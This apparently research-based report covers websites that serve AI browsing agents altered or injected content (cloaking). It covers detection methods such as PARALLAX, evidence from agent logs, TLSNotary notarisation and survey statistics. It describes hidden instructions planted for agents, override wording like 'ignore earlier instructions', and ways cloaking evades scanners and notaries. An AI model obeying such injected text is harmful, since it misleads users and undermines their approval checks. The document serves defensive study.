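A site can also avoid detection without recognising the scanner, by changing its page after a scan. This exploits what security engineers call the gap between time of check and time of use. Invernizzi and colleagues mention this as a possible tactic in advertising, where a page can pass review and turn malicious later. A reputation service that keeps its verdict for a week, for example, would apply it to whatever appeared at the address during that week.

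If an attacker changes the page for everybody, people can see the altered version while it is up. Cloaking removes that risk by showing the altered version only to agents. The site could send every visitor the same page for months, then serve agents a different copy for an afternoon.

In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues used an automated browser to revisit the live pages behind their collection and look for the 4,608 injections that had been in a page's main HTML. The text was gone in 1,583 cases (34%). Some of it had disappeared because listings had expired, forms had changed or content had been deleted. Sites might also have shown the automated browser different content, so the researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand.

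That check cannot distinguish deletion from cloaking, because the second visit used a different identity. Common Crawl's copies had been served to a crawler called CCBot, while the later visits came from browsers. If a site had shown the text only to AI crawlers, the text would have been missing from the pages sent to browsers, just as if the owner had deleted it. There is no evidence that this happened often.

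Other injections lasted a long time. The researchers looked for older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages it had stored, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures are partly a result of how the researchers found the pages, because web crawls tend to over-represent long-lived injections. A crawler that visits a page once a month will catch text that stays up all year, but it has only about a 3% chance of catching text that appears for a single day.

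A brief change to a page can have lasting effects. In Seiden and colleagues' experiment, chatbots kept repeating text after its source was gone. A scanner that checked the page during that time would find nothing wrong.

A scanner can miss a cloaked page if it waits even a few minutes before following a link. Two of the cloaking packages that Invernizzi and colleagues studied set a short-lived cookie, a small file the browser keeps and sends back, when a visitor opened the first page. They showed the real content only if the visitor clicked through before the cookie expired. Many crawlers save links for later or pass them to another machine, so they arrived without the cookie and got the harmless page. Invernizzi and colleagues had to make all their visits to a site within a short period and click on it as a person would. A scanner looking for agent-only pages would likewise have to complete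 a plausible task.

A filter at the agent avoids most of this delay because it checks the copy of the page that the agent is about to use. With a browsing agent, however, scripts can add text after the filter has read the page, so the filter has to check it again before each of the agent's steps.

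## Can a person check what an agent was shown?

To check what an agent was shown, a person needs a record from the agent's own visit, because the server may send a different page when the person opens the link the agent cited. Agent products vary widely in how much they record, and even a complete record doesn't prove to an outsider what the server sent.

### A recommendation and its citation

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a water-filter jug that removes lead, for under $60. The agent fetches a manufacturer's page. The server recognises the agent and adds to the agent's copy a false claim that an independent laboratory has certified the jug for removing lead. The agent recommends the jug and cites the page.

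The user opens the link and gets the ordinary page, which shows the same jug at $49 and promises "cleaner, safer water". The product, price and general claim match the recommendation, so the citation seems to confirm it. A more careful user looks for the certificate, can't find it, and probably concludes that the agent invented it. The user then complains to the agent's vendor instead of the manufacturer.

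A careful user who ignores claims missing from the public page won't be deceived by the false certificate. But this rule doesn't help when the agent's copy leaves something out. If a shop removed the cheaper jugs from the agent's copy of its catalogue, the link to the recommended jug would still open an accurate page.

### Approval before an action

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the help page for an agent that browses on OpenAI's computers, advises users to review a result and its source before relying on it. It also advises them, before confirming an action, to check the website, recipient, item, any price and what ChatGPT proposes to do.

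These checks are useful if the user makes them on the page in the agent's browser. A user who opens the site separately is checking a different copy. For example, the order form shown to people might offer one jug for $49, while the form shown to the agent adds a monthly filter subscription. A user who opens the link will see no subscription and may approve the purchase. They also won't see any instruction that the agent has already read and may act on later.

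The agent also writes its request for approval after reading the altered page, so the page may have influenced the request. Franklin and colleagues treat attempts to manipulate the human overseer as a separate class of trap.

OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites at launch. Notebookcheck reports that it now can, and that users can inspect the address and a preview of the login form before typing a password. Checking the address helps against an impostor site but not against cloaking, because a cloaking site serves both versions of the page from its real address.

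### What each kind of record reveals

A reviewer's record might be anything from the agent's own summary to everything the server sent. The table considers each type of record against the six forms of different treatment.

| Record | Forms it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Denial, if the agent reports the error | Most altered text, which the agent may repeat without comment |
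| Action log | Denial, if the log includes errors; sometimes the effects of agent-directed text, such as an unexpected download | The wording of the page |
| Screenshots | Denial, and any reduction, substitution or augmentation inside the picture | Text outside the picture or in the page's code, and pages fetched without being displayed |
| Text passed to the model | Denial, reduction, substitution, augmentation and agent-directed text | Prerendering, and anything the software removed first |
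| Full server response with headers | All six forms | Text that scripts fetched later, and which parts the model read |

A reviewer can detect most of these forms of cloaking only by comparing the page the agent got with the one people get. An error message or an instruction addressed to an AI system is suspicious by itself, but a false price looks like any other price.

Screenshots can mislead a reviewer when the agent reads a page's code. If the false certificate were in an image's text description, the screenshot would look exactly like the public page, and the reviewer might take it as proof that the site had served the agent that page. If an agent works only from screenshots, they are a complete record of what the model received from the page.

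An investigator would want both the server's response and the model's input. The response is evidence of what the site did, and the input shows which text could have influenced the answer.

### What agent products keep

Anthropic gives developers two web tools that leave very different records. According to *Web search tool*, a part of Anthropic's developer documentation, search results include each page's address, title and age, along with encrypted page text that Claude can use but the developer cannot read. Citations also include up to 150 characters of the cited passage, which could be enough to expose the false certificate if someone compared the quotation with the public page.

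According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the fetch tool returns a page's extracted text, its address and the time of retrieval. A developer who saves these results has most of what the model could have read, but the listed fields don't include the server's headers. Newer versions of both tools let Claude write code to filter the text before reading it, so what Claude reads may differ from the fetched text.

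*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025) found that the built-in fetch tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, returned an answer about the page instead of the page's text. A session transcript may therefore contain a summary of the altered page but not the page's wording.

Companies can retrieve transcripts from Claude Code and from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, through the Compliance API, an interface for administrators. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists the content of web tool calls among the records. The feature is in beta, and administrators have to switch it on in advance. Anthropic's training page *Visibility* warns that they cannot fill gaps in the record later, so a company that becomes suspicious after a bad purchase may find no transcript of the session.

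OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a product, since withdrawn, that kept screenshots and browsing history until the user deleted the conversation. OpenAI then removed them within 90 days. Administrators could see less, because their compliance logs included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions.

For the newer cloud browser, OpenAI advises users to review links and any screenshots that ChatGPT provides. It also offers a browser inside its desktop app, where the user can follow and inspect the page as the agent works. This is a much better check than opening the link afterwards, because the user sees the page the agent is using. The user would still have to recognize a cloaked page without the ordinary one for comparison.

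### Second visits and archived copies

A reviewer without a good record might send the agent back to the page and ask it to quote the passage about lead. This is a better test than opening the link themselves, because the request again comes from an agent. But the second request may never reach the server. Anthropic's fetch tool reuses stored results, and Shilkov found that Claude Code kept pages for 15 minutes, so two matching answers may come from a single visit.

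When the request does reach the server, many sites respond consistently. Chen and colleagues refetched the pages they had flagged four or five days later, using the same declared names and network. For AI names, 98.6% of refusals and 90% of alterations recurred. If alterations recur 90% of the time, one repeat fetch that shows no alteration cuts the odds that the site was altering the page to about a tenth of what they were.

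That calculation assumes that every visit comes from the same kind of visitor and that the site isn't trying to avoid detection, for example by showing the altered page only once to each IP address.

Web archives have a similar weakness, because an archive stores what the site sent to the archive's own crawler. In the water filter dispute, the archive would probably hold the ordinary page. That copy would be evidence of what people could read on that date, but not of what the agent was shown, and it might wrongly seem to clear the manufacturer. Asking an archive to save the page immediately has the same problem, since the archive still makes the request.

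An archived copy may not match the public page either. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 3.9% of popular sites sent altered text to a visitor that identified itself as Common Crawl's crawler. The same test flagged 0.9% of sites when the visitor was an ordinary browser.

### Why a saved page isn't proof

Even if the vendor had kept the full response with the false certificate in it, the manufacturer could still deny having sent it, because anyone can edit a saved file. The encrypted connection doesn't prove what the site sent, because the site proves its identity when the connection opens but does not sign the page itself.

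During the TLS handshake, the visitor and the server agree on shared secret keys. The server uses a key to calculate a message authentication code from each piece of data, and sends the code with the data. The visitor repeats the calculation to confirm that nobody changed the data on the way. But the visitor can also alter the text afterwards and use the key to calculate a matching code. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that TLS therefore guarantees the data's authenticity only to the two parties to the connection.

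People who trust a vendor may still accept its log, which could be enough for an internal investigation. The log is less convincing when the vendor uses it to deny that its agent made something up.

### Adding a witness to the connection

TLSNotary, an open-source protocol developed by a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation, addresses this by bringing a witness into the connection. The party that wants the evidence is the prover, and a witness acting on behalf of other people is a notary. In the protocol's main mode, a session has four steps:

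1. The prover connects to the site while the notary helps to operate the encryption. Each holds only part of the session keys. They use multi-party computation (MPC), a way of calculating with secrets that neither side reveals to the other.
2. The server replies as it would to any other visitor. Without a full set of keys, the prover cannot forge a reply.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the data, a code that fixes the contents without revealing them to the notary.
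4. The prover later discloses all or part of the page. Anyone can check that it matches the commitment and that the server's certificate is valid.

If the person who needs convincing acts as the witness, they don't have to trust anyone else. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) stresses that anyone who relies on a notary instead must trust it not to have colluded with the prover to invent the session. Requiring signatures from several independent notaries reduces this risk.

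Nobody can add a witness after the session has ended. This is a serious limitation for dynamic cloaking, because a user usually has no reason to suspect anything until the agent has read the page. The agent would have to notarise its visits routinely, or the investigator would have to hope that the site repeats its behaviour.

### The address the server sees

TLSNotary also has a faster proxy mode, in which the verifier forwards the encrypted traffic and the prover later proves that it belongs to a genuine session. According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), the connection then reaches the server from the verifier's network address, while in MPC mode it comes from the prover's. If a site sends its altered page only to a vendor's published addresses, an outside verifier in proxy mode would receive the ordinary page and certify that instead of the altered one.

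MPC mode avoids this problem only if the party running the agent uses it. A user could in principle notarise the visits of an agent on their own computer. For an on-demand fetcher such as Claude-User, only the vendor can, because it controls the software and the IP address.

A site might also recognise the notarised connection. According to TLSNotary, the connection's timing may have a distinctive pattern. The protocol supports only TLS 1.2, while current browsers also offer TLS 1.3, so a site that checks handshakes could tell this client from ordinary Chrome. PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused.

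### The cost of a notarised page

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports these average times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response, using software outside a browser:

| Connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

On slower connections, MPC mode spends most of its time uploading about 30 MB of cryptographic material before the visit begins. An agent that opened 50 pages one after another on the cable connection would spend about 12 minutes on notarisation and upload about 1.5 GB.

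Larger pages don't necessarily take much longer to notarise. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), a session on the cable connection took about 14.5 seconds whether the response was 1 KB or 51 KB, as long as the prover could disclose all of it. Keeping one byte of the larger response private raised the time to 17.4 seconds. A public product page contains nothing private, so the prover can use the faster method. But if scripts build the page from several server replies, the prover has to notarise those replies too.

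Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues applied the protocol to an agent's calls to language-model services in *VET Your Agent* (2025). Notarised calls typically took less than three times as long as direct ones, but calls to the fastest of the five models took nearly eight times as long by the 32nd message. The public notary they used accepted only 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session, which is too little for many web pages. Their own notaries accepted 64 KB in each direction. They did not test ordinary browsing, where an agent may contact dozens of sites.

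### What a notarised page can prove

A notarised copy of the water-filter page would prove that the manufacturer's web address returned the false certificate to one visitor. To show that the site gave people a different page, an investigator would need a second notarised copy, taken from an ordinary browser at nearly the same time, and would have to rule out a routine change to the page between the two visits.

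The proof also identifies only the server at the other end of the encrypted connection. If that server belongs to a CDN, the proof doesn't show whether the manufacturer or the CDN chose the altered page.

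## How can cloaking be told apart from a page that merely changes?

The simplest way to look for cloaking is to request a page twice, once under a browser's name and once under an agent's, and compare the two copies. An auditor can script this in a few minutes, but the results are hard to interpret because pages change on their own, the two visitors usually differ in more than their names, and an error message counts as a difference just as altered text does.

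News sites add headlines, shops rotate their offers, and many pages show the time. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) cites earlier research in which about 20% of pages had changed every time the researchers visited them. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) cites a more recent study of 1.7 million pages, in which even identical setups got different results.

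Chen and colleagues measured how much churn, meaning changes unrelated to who is visiting, misleads a simple audit. They fetched pages from popular sites repeatedly within a minute or two, identifying themselves as Chrome each time, and the text differed on 7.2% of the sites. When they compared Chrome's copy with the copies sent to declared AI visitors, the text differed on 7.7 to 8.9% of sites, depending on which AI visitor they declared. An auditor who had only the second result would report a lot of cloaking, though most of it would be ordinary churn.

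After ruling out ordinary changes to the page, a tester still has to work out what the site reacted to. A tester's script often differs from a browser in its name, its network and its inability to run JavaScript, and any of these could be why it receives a shorter page. A site that reacts to the name penalises agents for identifying themselves, which is different from penalising a script because it can't run JavaScript, a limitation it would have under any name.

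Refusals also distort the results. An error page shares almost no words with the real page, so a text comparison scores it as a very large change. A single hidden sentence addressed to a model barely changes the score, though it may do the user far more harm.

### Comparing a crawler's copies with each other

Researchers studying search-engine cloaking found a good way to account for churn, the ordinary changes in a page between visits. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, Wu and Davison in 2005 and Chellapilla and Chickering in 2006 compared a crawler's copy of a page with a browser's, and also compared two crawler copies with each other. Both crawler copies went to the same kind of visitor, so the difference between them measures churn. A page is suspicious only if the crawler's and browser's copies differ by more than that.

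Wu and Davison give the example of a college home page that features a different professor on each visit. If one browser copy is compared with one crawler copy, the page looks cloaked. A second browser copy features yet another professor, which shows that the page also changes between browser visits.

Downloading four copies of every page would be a heavy load for a search engine, so the researchers' 2006 design worked in two steps. It first compared one copy served to a crawler with one served to a browser, and kept the page only if the crawler's copy contained more than a set number of words or links that were missing from the browser's. It then downloaded a second copy of each kind and passed 162 features of the four copies to a classifier. On pages the researchers had labelled by hand, the classifier had 93% precision and 85% recall.

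The first step was suited to catching the spammers of the time, who stuffed the crawler's copy with popular search terms. It would work less well against cloaking aimed at agents. If a shop removed its cheaper products from the agent's copy, that copy would contain no extra words or links, and the filter would discard the page before it reached the classifier.

### Changing one signal at a time

Chen and colleagues built on this comparison with PARALLAX, a method that sends requests under a set of personas. Each persona combines a declared name, client software and a network address. To test the effect of the name, PARALLAX compares only personas that share the same client and network.

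In the main survey, one client program imitating Chrome sent every request from a university network and changed only the User-Agent string. It used Chrome's string and 14 others, including several controls that help explain differences in the responses.

| Declared name | What it means if this visitor is treated differently from Chrome |
|---|---|
| Firefox | The site distinguishes between browsers, or the measurement is picking up churn |
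| An invented research bot | The site treats unfamiliar bots differently |
| Headless Chrome or a Python library | The site reacts to common automation tools |
| Googlebot or Bingbot | The site may be using ordinary search-engine cloaking, or rejecting impostors |
| An AI fetcher or crawler | The site may be singling out AI, if the controls get the browser's page |

The last persona kept Chrome's name but requested the page in Markdown, a simple text format that some sites offer to machines. It was the 15th persona compared with Chrome.

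The researchers also changed the network on a sample of 2,000 sites, using a home connection and an Australian data centre. In a separate comparison they changed the client, running two versions of Chromium that execute a page's scripts. They used a statistical model to estimate how much the name, client and network each contributed to the chance of a refusal. They didn't use this model for altered text, because a page's text often changes when its scripts run, whatever name the visitor gives.

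### Eighteen requests for one page

PARALLAX requests each page 18 times, with at least two seconds between requests to the same site. The first and last requests use Chrome's name. The 15 personas come between them in random order, with one more Chrome request inserted at a random point. The series takes one or two minutes. The researchers repeated it for each site's home page and up to two pages linked from the home page.

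They used a series only if all three Chrome requests succeeded, which excluded sites that were briefly down or that also refused Chrome. A persona counted as refused if it got an error, a page from a bot-blocking service, or no reply within 25 seconds. For some temporary errors, the program retried once before recording a refusal. The text comparison included only pages that passed this test, so a block page never counted as altered text.

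### Calculating displacement

For the text comparison, the program extracts the main text of each copy and lists every run of five consecutive words. The distance between two copies is

distance = 1 − (runs found in both copies ÷ runs found in either copy).

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no run in common have a distance of 1. The distance between the first and last Chrome copies measures the page's churn. Displacement measures how far the agent's copy lies from the browser's, after allowing for that churn:

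displacement = distance from the agent's copy to the nearer Chrome copy − distance between the two Chrome copies.

In symbols, with *a* for the agent's copy, *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the first and last Chrome copies, and δ for distance, this is

Δ = min(δ(*r*₁, *a*), δ(*r*₂, *a*)) − δ(*r*₁, *r*₂).

In the main survey, the program flagged a page when its displacement exceeded 0.05. Two invented pages show how the rule works.

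| Page | Distance between Chrome copies | Agent's distance to the nearer Chrome copy | Displacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.26 | Flagged |
| News front page | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | Not flagged |

Comparing just two copies would have flagged both pages. On the news page, however, the agent's copy differs from a browser's copy barely more than the browser's copies differ from each other.

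Comparing each visitor's copy with the nearer Chrome copy helps when a page changes partway through the series. If an editor replaces an article after the eighth request, the earlier visitors' copies match the first Chrome copy and the later ones match the last, so the site doesn't appear to have singled out either group.

A displacement of 0.02 doesn't prove that the news site treated the agent like a browser. With churn of 0.20, the program flags the agent's copy only if it is more than 0.25 away from both Chrome copies. A site could make moderate changes to the agent's copy of a busy front page and stay below that limit.

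### Counting added text

Displacement also detects short additions poorly. Twelve new words in the middle of a 1,000-word page produce a distance of only about 0.02. Text in a code comment or an image description produces none, because it isn't part of the main text.

PARALLAX therefore has a second measure, called excess. It counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy, visibly or in hidden text, but in neither the first nor the last Chrome copy. It then subtracts the average number of words that those two Chrome copies add to each other. Suppose the agent's copy has 40 words in new sentences, while the last Chrome copy adds 12 words to the first and the first has 8 that are missing from the last. The excess is

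40 − (12 + 8) ÷ 2 = 30 words.

The threshold was 8 words on stable pages and up to 16 on volatile ones, so the program would flag this page. It flags any page that exceeds either the displacement threshold or the excess threshold.

### The Chrome request in the middle

The Chrome request at a random point in the series checks for false alarms. It identifies itself as a browser, so a site has no reason to treat it as an agent, and its random position exposes it to the same churn as the other personas. If the program flags the page returned for this request, it has mistaken churn for different treatment.

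Chen and colleagues set their thresholds to give false alarms on no more than 1% of sites, counting a site if any of its pages was flagged. They chose the thresholds on half of the sites and tested them on the other half, where the false-alarm rate was 0.9%. They could not have used the last Chrome copy for this test, because the displacement formula already uses it to measure churn.

The 1% limit applies to each declared name separately. An auditor who tried all 15 personas and reported every site that any of them flagged would have a higher false-alarm rate. It could reach 13.5% if every false alarm fell on a different site, though some would probably overlap.

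Repeat visits a few days later also helped to separate persistent treatment from chance. Most of the alterations for AI names recurred, but of the 41 pages the program had wrongly flagged for the middle Chrome request, it flagged only five again.

### Sorting the flagged pages

The program next sorts the altered pages into the forms of cloaking, mainly by checking whether one copy contains all the text of the other.

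The program searches the added passages for wording typical of text written for AI systems, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers also gave a language model the longer passages that only agents had received, marked as untrusted data, and had it sort them. They then read the suspicious ones themselves. This manual check mattered because the model labelled too many passages as aimed at AI, including block notices and requests to sign in.

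### Tests with planted differences

Nobody has a complete list of cloaking sites on the live web to check a detector against, so Chen and colleagues built 1,480 test pages from the text of 40 real articles. Each article had one unaltered version and 36 versions that their server altered only for visitors using AI names. In some, the server removed a tenth of the text, half of it, or everything after the first paragraph. In others, it changed digits, a paragraph or the whole article. It also made versions with 12 to 300 added words, placed in visible text, hidden text, comments, image descriptions or invisible characters. Every page had a changing headline and a timestamp, so even the unaltered pages changed somewhat.

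PARALLAX found 97% of the planted differences and raised no false alarms on the unaltered pages or on the copies served to non-AI names. The researchers also removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. The middle column of the table comes from their survey of real sites, and the last column comes from the test pages.

| Version | Sites flagged by chance | Planted differences found |
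|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.9% | 97.0% |
| Displacement only | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| Excess only | 0.7% | 89.4% |
| Only one Chrome copy for comparison | 0.7% | 77.4% |
| Churn not subtracted | 1.0% | 77.4% |
| False-alarm limit of 0.5% | 0.4% | 70.1% |
| Any difference in the text | 7.2% | 100% |

The simple comparison in the last row finds every case but raises eight times as many false alarms as the full method. Suppose an auditor checks 5,000 sites, of which 150 alter their pages for agents. At these rates, the simple comparison would flag all 150 and about 349 others, so only 30% of its reports would be right. The full method would flag about 146 of the 150 and 44 others, so 77% of its reports would be right. Someone would still need to inspect the results before accusing a particular site.

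The 97% figure also depends on the mix of test pages. Of the 36 alterations, 30 added text, which the program detects well. It found only 42% of the smallest reductions. Even if it had found every larger reduction, its recall for all reductions would have been about 81%. Its perfect score on text addressed to AI is probably too high as well, because the researchers wrote that text with the same constructions the program searches for. Among real websites, hand review found most of those that included such text only in the agents' copy.

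### Alterations that PARALLAX misses

The program compares text, so it cannot detect a different photograph or a link with the same wording but a different destination. It can also miss a false price, because changing one number on a 1,000-word page gives a distance of 0.01, well below the threshold. The excess measure would usually miss it too, because it skips any sentence in which most of the three-word runs appear in a browser's copy. The test pages with altered digits were easier to catch, presumably because many of the articles contained several numbers.

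The personas' requests also came from outside the AI vendors' networks, so a site that serves its altered page only to verified fetchers would not have sent it to them. The researchers' check with Anthropic's fetcher fills only part of that gap, since it involved one company and 326 addresses.

A site might detect the series of requests, since one network address gives many different names within two minutes. Refusals were about as common in the first four positions as in the last four, so the series doesn't seem to have made sites more likely to refuse requests. But that check doesn't cover altered text. A careful attacker could record the address and return the harmless page once the names started changing.

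The survey also covers only one week in October 2026, and sites change their rules. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of automated crawls, repeated a crawl after 91 days with a tool called SuperScraper and found that the share of landing pages blocking it had risen by 3.8 percentage points. An October audit may therefore be a poor guide to what agents receive in January.

### A simpler audit with repeated requests

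Auditors can use part of this method without running a large survey. *content-parity* (2026), a free tool by the developer Zulwatha, tests whether a site responds differently to a visitor that signs its requests cryptographically. It fetches the page three times without a signature to learn what changes anyway, then compares the signed copy with those copies. In a test of 300 sites, the content differed on 9 of the 239 hosts where a comparison was possible.

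The tool's published example shows how churn can still be reported as a difference even after three repeats. The tool reports that one company's home page differs for signed visitors, but the only missing text it lists is "51 ms". This looks like a time measurement that the page happened to display rather than special treatment. If the tool had the same false-alarm rate as PARALLAX, about two of the nine differences would be due to chance.

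Zulwatha also repeated some of the tests later. Four sites had appeared to treat signed and unsigned visitors differently in whether they showed a challenge page, but only three did so again, so the published count is three. Dropping the fourth guards against reporting a chance difference, but it would also exclude a site that cloaked only occasionally.

### When the tester's own software causes the refusal

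Repeating a request does not help if the tester's software causes the same misleading result every time. Lane (2026) describes such a mistake unusually clearly in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, a post on the blog API Evangelist. Lane was investigating the separate pages that *Time* magazine's website sends to AI visitors, and first made all the requests with the command-line program curl.

*Time*'s site refused requests naming GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User with error 406, but returned a page for some other AI names. Lane suggested a plausible business reason. *Time* seemed to be blocking training crawlers and live visits on behalf of users, while making money from the crawlers that supply AI search engines.

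Lane then sent the same three names from a Python program, and the site returned the AI page for all of them. Time's supposed policy had been an effect of the testing tool, curl.

The site refused curl when it used GPTBot's name, but accepted curl with Chrome's name and Python with GPTBot's name, so the refusal depended on the combination of client and name. Someone who varied only one of the two would have wrongly concluded that it alone caused the refusal.

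Lane tried different headers and an older version of the web protocol, but neither explained the result. That left the TLS handshake as the likely cause, since Fastly, the CDN involved, uses it in its bot-management service. Lane's explanation is that Fastly refuses a declared bot whose handshake looks like a script's. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a Python program's handshake normally looks like a script's too. Perhaps the rule singled out curl's handshake.

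The choice of tool also affects larger studies. *Beyond the Landing Page* reports that replacing ordinary Chromium with Patchright, browser-automation software designed to be harder to detect, reduced refusals by 6.4 percentage points on sites' internal pages but by only 0.3 points on landing pages. An audit that checked only landing pages would have found almost no difference between the two tools.

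PARALLAX imitates Chrome's handshake to avoid showing curl's. But a visitor that identifies itself as Claude-User and has Chrome's handshake may look like an impostor to a site that can recognize how the real fetcher connects. Chen and colleagues note that Anthropic's fetcher differed from their imitation in both its address and its client software. Either difference could explain why a site refused the imitation but admitted the fetcher.

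Lane now recommends repeating every audit with a second, unrelated client. If the two clients get different results, the tester knows that the client software affects the result. If the results match, the site could still be serving both clients a page it reserves for impostors.

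## How often do websites serve agents something different?

Popular websites often refuse visitors that use an AI agent's name but seldom send them altered text. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues found that about one site in five refused a program that identified itself as ChatGPT-User but served the same program when it identified itself as Chrome. About one in twenty sent ChatGPT-User a different page. Only four of the 4,705 sites had text addressed to AI systems that they sent to visitors using AI names but not to browsers, and none of the four was trying to steal anything.

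### Results for 4,705 popular sites

The researchers started with the first 10,000 domains in Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. Only 6,648 of them returned a web page to Chrome, partly because many popular domains serve other software or redirect visitors elsewhere. The researchers then merged near-duplicates, such as one search engine's 137 national domains, and kept the sites where their Chrome requests succeeded.

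The table shows how often sites treated each name differently from Chrome's. The first row is the extra Chrome request that measures false alarms.

| Declared name | Sites refusing it | Sites altering the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, extra request | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
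| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| CCBot | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| A common Python library | 23.1% | 2.6% |

Sending Firefox's name made almost no difference, so sites weren't reacting just to a changed user-agent string. ChatGPT-User was refused nearly four times as often as the invented bot, so about three-quarters of its refusals depended on sites recognising the name. But Googlebot and the Python library were refused at least as often. Most of these sites seem to refuse well-known names of automated software in general, which now include those of AI agents.

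In the survey, 1,522 sites (32%) refused at least one of the eight AI names. Of these, 726 refused all eight and 350 refused only the training crawlers. Only 16 refused only the on-demand fetchers, so few site owners seem to object specifically to visits made for a waiting user.

Refusal rates also varied by type of site. Travel sites refused on-demand fetchers most often, at 37%, followed by shops and health sites at 29% and government sites at 26%. The rate for software and documentation sites was only 11.5%. News sites refused training crawlers (28%) more often than Googlebot (18%), which suggests an objection to AI training. Government sites refused requests using Googlebot's name slightly more often than those using training crawlers' names, which looks more like a general policy against bots.

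Between 3.2 and 4.6% of sites altered the page for AI names, but 2.9% altered it for the invented bot. That leaves a difference of 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, or roughly 14 to 80 sites, that is specific to AI names.

### Repeat visits, other networks and less popular sites

Chen and colleagues repeated the whole survey four to five days later. On the 3,889 sites with usable results both times, each name's refusal rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points and its alteration rate by at most 0.5. The other 816 sites were excluded because not all the Chrome requests to them succeeded the second time. Those sites had refused AI names at an unusually high rate of 48%. Sites that are strict with bots apparently sometimes also refuse the researchers' imitation of Chrome, and excluding them makes the published refusal rates somewhat too low.

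The rates were lower from other networks. In a sample of 2,000 sites, 13.4 to 22.7% refused requests made under AI names from a home connection, and 6.6 to 16.4% refused them from a data centre in Australia. The data centre's rates were the lowest, which is odd because sites tend to distrust data centres. One likely reason is that the strictest sites also refused Chrome from there, which removed them from the count.

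Part of the gap also arises because the researchers requested only home pages from these two networks, whereas the university survey counted a site if it refused a request for any of up to three pages. Using a statistical model that compares the same sites across conditions, they estimate that a home connection lowers the chance of refusal by 3.3 percentage points. The names ranked in almost the same order, from most to least refused, on all three networks.

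Declaring an AI name led some sites to refuse even a real browser. Of the 1,028 sites that the researchers could reach under every combination of client and network, 19.3% refused a full copy of Chromium identified as ChatGPT-User, and 24.8% refused one identified as GPTBot.

Less popular sites were less likely to refuse on-demand fetchers, the agents that work for a user. The researchers sampled 6,000 domains ranked between 10,000 and one million and got usable results from 2,047. Of these sites, 19.7 to 22.1% refused training crawlers, not far below the rates for popular sites, but only 7.8 to 10.9% refused on-demand fetchers.

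### Cloudflare and Akamai

A site's owner may not have written the rule that blocks an agent. Cloudflare and Akamai, two content delivery networks (CDNs), answer requests for 49% of the popular sites in the survey, but those sites account for 75% of the refusals of requests made under AI names. Most refusals from sites behind each company came with that company's own block or challenge page, so the CDN enforced the rule in those cases, even if the site's owner had chosen it.

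The two companies' customers refuse different visitors:

| CDN | Sites refusing the invented bot | Sites refusing ChatGPT-User |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | 32% | 45% |
| Cloudflare | 0.9% | 27% |

Sites behind Akamai tend to refuse bots in general, and they refuse bots with an AI name only somewhat more often. Sites behind Cloudflare let nearly all unfamiliar bots through but refuse certain bots by name. Among less popular Cloudflare sites, 25% refused GPTBot and 9% refused ChatGPT-User, which fits a default rule against training crawlers.

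The server returned error 403 ("forbidden") in 82% of refusals and error 402 (a request for payment) in 3.9%. In another 7%, it didn't answer in time.

Other CDNs may be stricter still. *The AI Crawler Block Index* (2026), by HasData, a company that sells web-scraping services, reports a test that sent requests under GPTBot's name to 2,096 sites in July 2026. Sites behind the CDN Fastly blocked the requests outright 61.5% of the time. Sites behind Cloudflare blocked them outright 16.9% of the time and returned a challenge page another 24.7% of the time. Sites behind Amazon's CloudFront served the requests 78.5% of the time. However, more than half the sites tested were news publishers, so a CDN could look strict because many of its customers are publishers that chose to block GPTBot.

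### What Anthropic's own fetcher received

In the main survey, the visitor calling itself Claude-User did not come from Anthropic, and any site could have detected this by checking the visitor's IP address against Anthropic's published list. Sites have good reason to check, because GreyNoise has observed credential hunters using such names.

To learn how sites treat the real fetcher, Chen and colleagues tried to fetch 326 pages with Claude's fetch tool, including 180 that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it. The tool retrieved 77% of those 180 pages, including 90% of those behind Akamai and 80% of those behind Cloudflare. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and sites blocked it on only 2%.

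With 180 pages, the 77% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Anthropic's fetch tool can return stored copies, so some of the successes may not have been live visits. Even so, most of the refusals in the survey were evidently aimed at a visitor that couldn't prove it was Claude-User.

If the fetcher could read 77% of the pages on the sites that refused its imitator, Claude-User would be unable to read about 4% of popular sites, not the headline 17.7%. In most of those cases, the fetcher itself would not have tried to visit. This estimate is rough because the test counted pages and the survey counted sites. Nobody has run the same test on OpenAI's or Perplexity's fetchers.

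The survey's figures are a better guide for agents whose makers publish no addresses, including those built from open-source software. Such an agent looks like an impostor if it uses a vendor's name. If it uses a new name, it resembles the invented research bot, which websites refused far less often.

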